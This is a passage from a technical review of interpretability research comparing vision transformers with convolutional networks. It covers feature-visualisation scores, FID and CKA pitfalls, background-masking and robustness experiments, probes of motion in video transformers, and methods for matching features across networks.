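| ConvNeXt | 93 / 60 | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 |
| DenseNet | 93 / 25 | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 |

In the MACO figures, the judges recognised on average 91% of the images from ResNet50V2, 81% from FlexiViT and 64% from ViT. This gap may reflect the choice of judges rather than the quality of the images, because all six judges are convolutional, like ResNet50V2. If they rely on the same textures and shapes as ResNet50V2, a good picture of what ViT has learned would still score lower.

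Two results complicate this explanation. EfficientNet and ConvNeXt recognised more images from FlexiViT than from ResNet50V2, so not all convolutional judges do better on the convolutional network's images. The gap also disappears with the Fourier method, where the averages are 38% for ResNet50V2 and 40% for each transformer. If the judges were simply better at recognising images from convolutional networks, the gap should probably appear with both methods. MACO may suit ResNet50V2 particularly well, or the Fourier images may be too poor for the judges' advantage to show.

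Adding transformer judges would help to separate these possibilities. If both kinds of judge ranked the ResNet50V2 images above the ViT images by a similar margin, bias towards a judge's own architecture would be an unlikely cause. Görgün and colleagues' CLIP judge is a transformer (ViT-B/32), and its scores didn't consistently favour either architecture. Its scores for MACO, the Fourier method and Plug-In Inversion were highest for ViT-L-32, which has the same patch size as the judge, but this wasn't true for VITAL.

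### FID and the network that supplies the features

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how closely a set of synthesised images resembles a set of real ones. A network converts every image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean and spread of those features in the two sets. For a single feature it is

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for the synthesised images, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for the real ones. The full version also takes account of correlations between features. Lower is better, and 0 means that the means and spreads match exactly.

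FID scores are comparable only when the same network supplies the features, because FID depends on the scale of those features. Suppose a single feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 over the synthesised images, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 over the real images. The FID is (3 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. If another network computes the same feature on a scale ten times as large, the FID for the same images is 500.

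Görgün and colleagues describe their choice in two ways. They introduce FID as a score "on the respected model", which presumably means the network that produced the images, but later say that the features come from ResNet50. A table in their supplement gives both versions, and the figures in the main paper match the first. These are the results for MACO:

| Network visualised | FID with its own features | FID with ResNet50 features |
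|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.8 | 418.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 62.6 | 369.6 |
| ResNet50 | 360.7 | 360.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 947.0 | 371.5 |
| ViT-L-32 | 2,318.9 | 280.8 |

The main paper's scores, in the first column, can't rank architectures because every row uses a different scale. By those scores, MACO's images from DenseNet121 would be over a thousand times more realistic than those from ViT-L-32, but with ResNet50 features, ViT-L-32 has the best score and DenseNet121 the worst.

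Even on one network, the measure's ranking of methods can change with the features used to compute it. On ViT-L-32, the Fourier method beats MACO with the network's own features (1,983 against 2,319, where lower is better), but MACO wins with ResNet50 features (281 against 332). The same reversal happens on ConvNeXt-base. VITAL beats both methods on every network with either set of features, so the paper's main claim still holds.

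Fel and colleagues took the features for all their images from one network, Inception v3, so the FID scores are at least on a common scale. MACO's FID was 231 for FlexiViT, 242 for ViT and 313 for ResNet50V2. By this measure the transformers' images are more realistic, although the six judges recognised those from ResNet50V2 most often. FID and recognition measure different things, since an image can contain recognisable peacock feathers without looking like a photograph. Which architecture gives "better" visualisations can therefore depend on the score, even within a single paper.

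### Different paths through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) studied how the network processes a visualisation, rather than how judges and participants respond to it. If a synthesised image of a cat shows the features InceptionV1 uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do, and not just in the last layer.

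They tested this on class outputs, where everyone knows what the unit should detect. In each layer they measured the similarity of activations (by rank correlation) for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a synthesised image of its class. They then rescaled the third value:

(S_synthesised − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

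A result of 1 means that the network processes the synthesised image as it would another photograph of the class, and 0 means that the similarity is no greater than between photographs of different classes. If the similarities were 0.50 for the same class, 0.30 for different classes and 0.32 for the synthesised image, the result would be 0.1.

The result was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of InceptionV1's layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthesised image may have unusual colours or edges, which would affect early layers. They don't think this accounts for the low result in the middle layers, which other researchers describe as detecting complex patterns and parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualisation, at least in this form, doesn't explain how the network processes natural images.

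The evidence covers one method and one convolutional network. In *Prototype Generation* (2023), Tagade and Rumbelow replied with a stricter form of feature visualisation that doesn't rely on training data. They reported that the internal activations of their synthesised images followed similar paths to those of natural images. If so, the unnatural paths are caused by particular methods, not by feature visualisation in general.

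Geirhos and colleagues point out that natural paths don't prove that an image is a good explanation. They consider passing their check necessary for a method to be trustworthy, but not sufficient. VITAL should pass almost automatically, because it matches the activations of real photographs, irrelevant content included. The check is more informative for methods that don't optimise for it directly. Running it on both a transformer and a convolutional network would show whether the same method is equally faithful to both.

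Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing how it handles natural images.

### What a best input can predict

Geirhos and colleagues then asked how well a perfect visualisation would let us predict a unit's activation, f(x), for a new image x. Suppose every pixel is between 0 and 1, and we know the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, as well as the activations themselves, f_max and f_min.

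Predicting the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error if we know only that f is a neural network. Given any rule and any such function, the rule is off by at least half the range on some other function with exactly the same visualisations. A second theorem shows that we can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

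Two functions of a single pixel x can have the same best and worst inputs but give very different outputs in between. For example, suppose both functions increase from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The first reaches 0.98 by x = 0.1 and then rises slowly to 1, while the second rises slowly to 0.02 by x = 0.9 and then quickly to 1. At x = 0.5, the first gives about 0.99 and the second about 0.01.

The result holds even for some very simple functions. With two pixels, f(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ and f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). On the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.1 and the second 0.9. The earlier result that the best input for a linear filter is a picture of the filter depended on fixing the length of the whole image. Here each pixel only has to stay between 0 and 1, so the best input sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1, whatever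 the weight's size.

Visualisations can help if we know more about the function. For example, if its activation can't change quickly between similar images, an image close to the one that maximises it must also have a high activation. Geirhos and colleagues show that a strong enough limit on this rate of change makes it possible to tell whether the activation f(x) for an image x is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

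The theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible network, but a trained network isn't an arbitrary function, and people do predict its activations better than chance. A more practical concern is how well they predict less extreme activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated their test on ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, taking the strongly activating photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top and making the weakly activating ones slightly less extreme too. People's scores fell almost to 50% when the reference images were synthesised, and fell sharply, though not as far, when they were photographs.

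A visualisation that helps someone recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly may reveal very little about how the unit responds to ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses about a network, and other methods to confirm them.

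## Testing a suspected difference by changing the input

Ghiasi and colleagues used this approach in 2022. While synthesising images, they noticed that vision transformers consistently produced better backgrounds than convolutional networks. One unit in ViT-B/16, for example, seemed to respond to grass and snow, and on a photograph of a wolf it was active over the surroundings but not the animal. The better backgrounds could have come from the optimisation rather than from what the models had learned. But if transformers really learn more about backgrounds, they should also recognise more real photographs than convolutional networks do when shown only the background, which is easy to check.

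### Hiding the object or the background

Some ImageNet photographs come with bounding boxes, rectangles that mark the labelled object. Ghiasi and colleagues masked everything inside the boxes to leave only the background, or everything outside them to leave only the object. They measured normalised top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.5%.

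| Network | Type | Full image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 98.4% | 93.9% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ViT-L/32 | Transformer | 99.3% | 93.9% | 31.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 99.6% | 96.2% | 33.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | Convolutional | 96.1% | 86.8% | 15.9% |
| DenseNet121 | Convolutional | 96.6% | 89.6% | 17.5% |
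| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |

With only the background visible, the weakest transformer scored 8 points higher than the best convolutional network. Yet removing the background lowered the transformers' scores by only 3 to 5 points, compared with 7 to 9 for the convolutional networks. The transformers apparently made better use of the background but depended on it less, which is quite possible if they can often recognise a wolf from either the animal or the surrounding snow alone.

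The object-only figures are less reliable than the background-only ones. As Ghiasi and colleagues point out, a rectangle around a wolf also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet, which would help a network that is good at using backgrounds. The background-only images have less of this problem because the object rarely extends beyond its box, but the shape of the masked rectangle still reveals the object's proportions, and objects from other classes stay visible. The photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, so a network might recognise a picture it had seen before.

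Ghiasi and colleagues also passed test images through a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes and colours. As they removed more detail, the ResNets' accuracy fell much faster than the transformers'.

The filter test is evidence against transformers depending on fine detail, even though the excess high-frequency energy in Fel and colleagues' ViT images might suggest that they do. Both results can be right, because gradient ascent isn't limited to patterns that occur in photographs, while the filter test shows what the network needs to recognise photographs.

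### Is architecture the cause?

The masking test shows a difference between two groups of pretrained networks, but the groups differed in more than architecture. Ghiasi and colleagues downloaded them from different public collections, and the networks varied in training data, data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and size. Size looks like a weak explanation, because going from a Base to a Large transformer with the same patch size added only 2 to 3 points to the background-only score, while the two groups' averages are 13 points apart. The differences in training are harder to rule out.

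Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared networks trained on the same data, first a large version of ImageNet and then the usual 1,000-class version. Their background test pastes an object onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a different one. The more a network relies on backgrounds, the more accuracy it should lose when the background comes from a different class.

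| Network | Type | Parameters | Same-class background | Wrong-class background | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88M | 94.0% | 90.4% | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86M | 92.4% | 88.0% | 4.3 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87M | 90.9% | 86.5% | 4.5 |
| BiT-R101x3 | Convolutional (ResNet) | 387M | 81.2% | 76.7% | 4.5 |
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional (ResNet) | 25M | 83.2% | 76.2% | 7.0 |

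ViT-B/16 relies less on backgrounds than the small ResNet does, which fits the object-only column above. That difference doesn't generalise to all transformers and convolutional networks, because ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that borrows a lot from transformers but has no attention, relies on backgrounds even less. This makes attention a less likely reason for coping well without the right background. The test doesn't directly check the background-only result, since it measures how much a misleading background hurts rather than how much an isolated one helps.

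Another experiment by Pinto and colleagues counts against the idea that transformers generally use more sources of information than convolutional networks. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class, and fine-tuned each network on these pairs. Both kinds of network learned the easier half, the digit. Randomising the digit reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, while randomising the photograph made almost no difference. ViT-L/16 was the only partial exception, losing about 4 percentage points when the photograph was randomised.

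Pinto and colleagues kept each network's usual training recipe because they wanted to compare networks at their best. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) had instead matched the training recipes step by step. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million parameters against ResNet-50's 25 million). After 100 passes through the training data, the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

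One apparent difference between transformers and convolutional networks came from their training. In an attack that covers up to a tenth of the image with misleading patches of texture, DeiT-S, a transformer, kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, only 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and with random changes such as distortions. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when trained with the same two kinds of augmentation. The masking test also replaces rectangles in images, so whoever repeats it should match augmentation like CutMix in particular.

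Another difference survived on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted to keep their shapes but not their textures. DeiT-S scored 13.0% and ResNet-50 scored 8.3%, or 10.8% with the best recipe that Bai and colleagues could find. They attributed the gap to the transformer's "self-attention-like architectures". Pinto and colleagues object that the shortened recipe handicaps DeiT, which reaches 79.9% on ordinary images with 300 training passes. If anything, that objection makes the gap more convincing, because DeiT scored higher despite the handicap.

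Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, went on to test which part of the architecture was responsible. They trained every network with the same 300-pass recipe. On Stylized-ImageNet, DeiT-S scored 16.2% and a modified ResNet scored 10.6%. Replacing the ResNet's opening layers with a single layer that cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, as a vision transformer does, raised its score to 17.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.7% to 78.5%. With larger filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers as well, their best convolutional network reached 18.6%. It also beat DeiT-S on drawings and other unusual renderings of ImageNet objects.

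So architecture did matter here, but attention wasn't necessary. Cutting the image into patches accounted for much of the gain. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested backgrounds, so the cause of the original masking result is still unresolved. Their networks would still be useful for visualisation, because a ResNet with a patch layer and one without, trained the same way, differ far less than a ResNet and a ViT do. If adding the patch layer made the ResNet's synthesised images look more like a transformer's, attention would be an unlikely explanation for the resemblance.

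### Separating appearance from motion in video

A synthesised video that barely moves raises a similar question, whether the network ignores motion or the method failed to show it. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured this on real videos. They call information static if a single frame can supply it, such as colour and texture, and dynamic if it takes several frames. They made two kinds of video pair:

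- a dynamic pair is one video repainted in two artistic styles, so the movement is the same but the colours and textures differ;
- a static pair is one video in a single style with its frames shuffled differently, so each frame's content is the same but the order differs.

For each channel, they correlated its average activation on the first video of each pair with its average activation on the second. A channel that responds to colour should give similar values for a static pair and different ones for a dynamic pair. Let S be the average correlation over a layer's channels. The static share of the layer is then

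exp(S_static) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1)]

and the dynamic share has exp(S_dynamic) on top. The 1 is the correlation for two identical videos. (The printed formula adds up the correlations instead of averaging them, but only an average gives 1 for identical videos.)

Kowal and colleagues describe these shares as percentages of units, which can mislead. The formula would give a dynamic share of 16% even if shuffling changed nothing (S_static = 1) and repainting destroyed all similarity (S_dynamic = 0). The last two columns below therefore convert the shares back into correlations. The shares come from *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), the longer version of the study.

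| Network | Training data | Dynamic share | Static share | S_dynamic | S_static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| SlowOnly | Something-Something V2 | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly | Kinetics-400 | 27.3% | 30.9% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| FastOnly | Something-Something V2 | 28.5% | 23.0% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

SlowOnly and FastOnly are the two branches of the convolutional network SlowFast, trained separately. SlowOnly has 32.5 million parameters and takes 8 frames, while FastOnly has 0.6 million and takes 32. On Kinetics, shuffling the frames left SlowOnly's last layer almost unchanged. FastOnly was much more sensitive to frame order, especially after training on Something-Something V2, where classes differ by the direction of a movement. The shorter version of the study gave higher dynamic shares for that dataset, 28.2% for SlowOnly and 31.6%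 for FastOnly, so the effect of the training data on the dynamic share is smaller than it first seemed.

The architecture comparison covered six convolutional networks (C2D, I3D, X3D, SlowOnly, FastOnly and SlowFast) and two transformers (MViT and TimeSformer), all trained on Kinetics. In the last layer, every single-branch network except FastOnly was biased towards static information. Kowal and colleagues also sorted individual channels by whether each correlation exceeded 0.5. Single-branch convolutional networks and transformers again gave similar results, with nearly all channels either static or "joint", meaning that both correlations exceeded 0.5. SlowFast's fast branch, however, had many purely dynamic channels.

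The two architectures differed more in their middle layers. The dynamic share hardly changed with depth in the 3D convolutional networks, but in the transformers it rose until about halfway and then levelled off or fell slightly. A method that visualises only class outputs, as LEAPS does, could easily miss this.

However, the networks didn't all receive the same input. I3D, X3D and SlowOnly took 8 frames spaced 8 apart, MViT took 16 frames spaced 4 apart, and TimeSformer took 8 frames spaced 32 apart. Objects move much further between TimeSformer's frames, which could affect what it learns about motion regardless of its architecture.

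Shape can also affect the measure, because repainting a video leaves the outlines of its objects. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a channel that detects round things may therefore count as dynamic. C2D has no filters that span several frames, yet its dynamic share was about the same as that of I3D and SlowOnly. Kowal and colleagues take this to mean that those 3D networks had learned little about motion, but the measure could instead have a high baseline that comes from shape.

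A further test suggests that the measure tracks something a network uses. In a SlowFast network trained on Something-Something V2, switching off the most dynamic channels lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number of static channels or randomly chosen ones.

### Freezing and shuffling frames

Shuffling can also show how much frame order matters for a dataset. Kowal and colleagues retrained SlowOnly and FastOnly on videos with shuffled frames and tested them on shuffled videos. Accuracy fell much more on Something-Something V2 than on Kinetics-400. It also fell little on Diving48, even though its creators had designed it to require motion and its classes are dives that can differ by a single rotation or flip. Networks can evidently classify Kinetics videos without much information about frame order, as Bertasius and colleagues' results with a frame-by-frame transformer had already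 suggested.

Mänttäri and colleagues used masks that freeze chosen frames to compare a 3D convolutional network with a convolutional LSTM, but they didn't include a transformer. *Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2022) tested both convolutional networks and transformers on videos with many kinds of alterations, including temporal ones. On Kinetics-400, a convolutional network coped best with the temporal changes, but by a very small margin. On Something-Something V2, a transformer did clearly better. On UCF101, transformers did better with pretraining and convolutional networks did better without it.

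The Something-Something V2 result may be a sign that transformers learn time well, as the study suggests, but a network that ignored frame order would also perform just as well on shuffled clips. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher needs clips whose correct label depends on frame order. For example, if someone reverses a clip of "moving something from left to right", a network that understands the motion should change its answer.

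### Motion and physics inside video transformers

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such information directly in three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2. Both are video transformers that learn without labels, V-JEPA 2 by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of a video and VideoMAE-v2 by filling in hidden pixels. The researchers trained a probe at every layer, which is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations.

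One probe classified events as possible or impossible, such as an object that vanishes or a cube that turns into a cone. Its accuracy was close to 50% in V-JEPA 2's early layers, then rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. It was highest in the middle third and declined towards the output. In generated videos of a rolling ball, where the exact motion was known, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. The mid-depth peak resembles what Kowal and colleagues had found in two older transformers with a quite different measure, and makes the middle layers a sensible place to look for motion when visualising a video transformer.

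A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it, so Joseph and colleagues also intervened on the network. In the layers where direction first appears, some attention heads attend mainly to nearby patches and frames. Suppressing this local attention in both space and time reduced the probe's R² for direction (the share of variation it explains) from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs, which contain no motion, fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. Suppressing only the attention to nearby frames cut accuracy on impossible events from 78.3% to 51.9%, which is roughly chance.

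The results on direction also suggest that visualising single units would give an incomplete picture. Many feed-forward neurons prefer a direction of motion, and their preferences together cover the full circle. Each neuron's response varies smoothly with direction. If the response follows (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle from the preferred direction, motion 60° away still produces 75% of the maximum. A synthesised video would probably show the preferred direction but not the wide range of directions that also produce a response. Changing the activations along one direction in activation space, found by a probe, also had little effect, leaving the decoded motion more than 80° from the target. Changing them along dozens of such directions together brought the error below 0.5°.

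How much physics these networks have learned is less clear. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 on IntPhys 2, a harder and more varied set of possible and impossible events, and the results stayed near chance at every layer. They suggest that the earlier success depended on the simpler benchmark. The possible and impossible versions in that benchmark differ only at a single frame, so a probe might succeed by detecting a sudden break in the video. Joseph and colleagues also found that the ability to detect shuffled videos appears at the same depth, which would fit this explanation.

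Camera motion was much easier to read. Across 15 tasks, such as telling whether the camera pans left or zooms in, the probes averaged between 90% and 94% on ROC AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a video with the motion above one without it. The best layers were usually 60–70% of the way through the network. Musa and colleagues also tracked V-JEPA 2's activations during single clips with a moving camera and found that they often traced a smooth curve. Feature visualisation can maximise a single direction in activation space, but that direction would describe only part of such a curve.

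In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) compared two bowling videos, a strike and a gutter ball, in another video transformer. A probe distinguished them with 100% accuracy from the first layer, long before the network could have computed what happened to the pins. This accuracy was misleading because the probe was detecting superficial differences between the clips. Copying activations from the strike run into the gutter-ball run was more informative. In layers 4 to 9, copying from feed-forward layers reproduced 42–60% of the difference in the final layer, and copying from attention layers reproduced 38–54%. Chereddy acknowledges that, with only one pair of videos, even this result could reflect details of the two scenes.

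These studies compare transformers with one another, so they can't show whether convolutional networks represent motion differently. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) come closest to addressing that question in *Beyond Head Importance*. They disabled attention heads in four video transformers, and looked most closely at V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Disabling the quarter of V-JEPA's heads that attend to the nearest patches lowered accuracy on ten actions by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 points for the quarter that had seemed most important when ranked individually.

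Yang and colleagues then fixed each disabled head's attention at its average weight for every offset in space and time. The head now combined each position's neighbours in the same way across all positions and videos, much as a 3D convolution does. This recovered 56% of the loss, and 75% for the quarter of heads that attend to the nearest frames.

Convolution could therefore do a good part of what local attention does in V-JEPA. To find out whether a convolutional network would learn to do it, someone would have to train both kinds of network on the same videos, with the same objective and frame spacing, and then run the same probes and interventions on each.

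## Matching features across networks

If convolution can perform some of the functions of V-JEPA's local attention, different architectures may learn much the same features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a general rule, the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. If the hypothesis is right, we can learn something about networks that nobody has visualised from a picture of a curve detector in InceptionV1.

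The evidence in 2020 came from convolutional networks, where a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, kept turning up in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and residual networks. Researchers later found curve detectors in a vision transformer, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also lists edges and low-frequency textures as features that both architectures learn. But it compares the transformer's position detectors to units in language models, not convolutional networks, and attributes them to the position vectors that the network adds to its tokens. So some features probably depend on the architecture.

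Researchers have tried to measure how much two networks have in common by comparing whole layers and by matching features one at a time, because a few familiar examples aren't enough to determine this.

### Comparing whole layers

The most popular score of representation similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. To compute it, run the same images through both networks and record one layer's activations in each. Let X hold the first layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the second layer's. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

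CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when the two layers agree on which images are alike.

Suppose two layers process four images: a brown dog, a white dog, a brown car and a white car. Layer X has one neuron, which outputs 1 for dogs and −1 for cars. Layer Y has a neuron with the same outputs and a second one that outputs 1 for brown things and −1 for white things. Then XᵀY = (4, 0), XᵀX = 4, and YᵀY has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is 16 / (4 × √32) = 0.71. Both layers distinguish dogs from cars, but only Y distinguishes the colours.

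Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare a transformer layer with a ResNet layer without matching units to channels, even if the layers have different widths. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number doesn't change the result.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner et al., 2021) used CKA to compare four ViTs with two ResNets, mostly trained on JFT-300M, a very large Google image dataset. The ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. The ViTs' layers were much more similar to one another throughout the network.

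Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT. The upper half resembled the next third or so of the ViT, and the ViT's final third was less similar to every ResNet layer. They think these last layers mainly work on the class token. By their similarity measure, the middle of a ResNet best matches around the third block of a 12-block ViT, so someone who compares synthesised images from the midpoint of each network may be looking at different stages of processing.

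Part of the difference comes from attention. In the lowest ViT layers, some attention heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others attended across the whole image. Raghu and colleagues grouped heads from the first block, from the most local to the most global, and compared each group's output with early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the heads attended to more distant patches, so the early global information seems to produce different features. Training data also mattered. When they trained the two largest ViTs only on ImageNet, the early layers didn't learn to attend locally, and the networks were much less accurate.

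The similarity between ViT's layers seems to depend on residual connections. Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio of the size of what each connection passes on unchanged to the size of what the layer adds. The ratio was higher in ViT than in ResNet, which suggests that ResNet's residual connections carry less of the information. The researchers also trained ViTs without residual connections in one block. The layers before that block had little similarity to those after it, and removing the connections from a middle block reduced accuracy by 4%.

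### How the score can mislead

Suppose the colour neuron in layer Y responds three times as strongly, giving 3 and −3. YᵀY now has 4 and 36 on its diagonal, and CKA drops from 0.71 to 0.11, even though Y still contains an exact copy of X's only neuron. Strengthening the colour neuron's response further would push CKA towards 0. Yamins and Nayebi prove the general result that a linear map can predict one layer perfectly from another while their CKA tends to zero. However, a CKA close to 1 guarantees good linear prediction.

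One unusual image can also wreck the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a layer with a copy of itself in which a single image's activations have moved a long way in some direction. As the distance grows, the score approaches

(1/n) · (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D

for a large number of images n. Here x is the moved image's original activation vector, measured from the mean, and D is the effective number of dimensions the layer uses. With 10,000 images, a vector of typical length and D = 100, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 images have exactly the same activations in both versions. The change needn't affect the network's output either, because the next layer can simply ignore that direction.

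CKA can also stay high after a layer has lost important information. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components (independent directions of variation) from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of them before the CKA difference from the original layer was bigger than the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%.

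*Geometric Stability* (2026) found that removing only the largest component from artificial data cut centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score, from 1 to 0.27. CKA mostly depends on a few high-variance directions, whether or not the network relies on them.

Ding and colleagues got better results from the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It was still not very sensitive, as it detected the damage to BERT only after 85% of the components had been removed and accuracy had fallen to 70%.

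These weaknesses make the uniform layers in ViTs harder to interpret. Davari and colleagues cite work that traced a different pattern of high similarity, among the late layers of large networks, to a few dominant images. A few strong directions that persist through a ViT could likewise make its layers look more alike than they are. The measurements of attention distance and residual connections don't have this problem, because they don't use CKA.

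### Matching single neurons

CKA gives one number for a whole layer, so it can't tell us whether two networks both have a curve detector. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for individual units that respond alike. They used three versions of ResNet50 and two vision transformers, which had learned in different ways, along with several generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. The method compares each network with one of the generators:

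1. Generate 1,600 images and run them through the other network, recording where in each image every unit is active.
2. Pair every unit in the generator with every unit in the other network. For each pair, enlarge the smaller activation map to the size of the larger one, and compute the correlation over all images and positions.
3. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five best matches.
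4. Repeat this for the other networks, and group the units that match the same generator unit.
5. Merge groups whose generator units also match each other, since several units may respond to the same thing.

The researchers compare activations after the ReLU or GELU because these gave the most distinct maps. This fits the earlier argument that these activation functions make single neurons meaningful.

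Each search typically found about 50 shared concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish usually photographed in the hands of whoever caught it, these included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. This is direct evidence that convolutional networks and transformers can share features. Fifty concepts is a small share of what the networks contain, since a ViT of this size has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. But 50 probably understates the overlap between any two networks, because a concept had to appear in every network and each search covered a narrow set of images.

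Two units matched through a generator may also be only weakly correlated with each other. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with the same generator unit, the correlation between them could be as low as 2 × 0.8² − 1 = 0.28. At 0.7, they might not be correlated at all. Measuring the correlation between the two units directly would show how well they match.

Dravid and colleagues use a form of model inversion to see what a match represents. They record the classifier unit's activation map on a photograph, then search for a generator input that gives the matching generator unit the same map. Repeating the search from several random starts gives different images that share a concept. For one unit that was active on a red hat, the shared concept was the colour red.

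The synthesised image never passes through the classifier, though, so it shows only what the generator's unit does. The claim that the classifier's unit does the same still depends on the original correlation. Running each finished image through the classifier would be an easy way to test that claim.

The method can also match units for the wrong reason. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the "tongue" units in a generator and a ResNet50 were both active where the tongue would normally be. The units may have learned where tongues appear rather than what tongues look like.

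Dravid and colleagues couldn't get the method to work on diffusion models, but *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows matches between diffusion transformers and CLIP-style vision transformers at four model sizes.

### One dictionary for several networks

Single neurons often mix several features, so some shared features may not show up as matching neurons. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one sparse autoencoder for several networks at once. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of 6,144 features. One training step works as follows:

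1. Pick one of the networks at random and encode its activations on a batch of images as a few active features.
2. Use those features to reconstruct the activations of every network on the same images.
3. Add up the errors, and update the chosen network's encoder and decoder to reduce them.

Feature 500, for example, should then represent the same thing in all the networks. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the final layers of DinoV2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images) and a ViT classifier. They say the features are shared across architectures, but all three networks are vision transformers, so the study doesn't show whether a convolutional network would share them.

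One of the two measures of sharing is how evenly a feature fires across the three networks, expressed as an entropy between 0 and 1. A feature that fires equally often in all three scores 1, and one that fires equally often in two and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3 = 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, and another group clustered around 0.6.

Firing equally often is a weak requirement, because two networks could do so on entirely different images. The stricter measure counts how often a feature fires in all three networks on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, this was 50–80% of the time. Averages over the top 1,000 were much lower:

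| Network | Firings shared by all three networks | Features a separate autoencoder also found | Average match for the 1,000 most shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DinoV2 | 26.6% | 26% | 0.65 |
| SigLIP | 34.4% | 23% | 0.40 |
| ViT | 32.6% | 38% | 0.52 |

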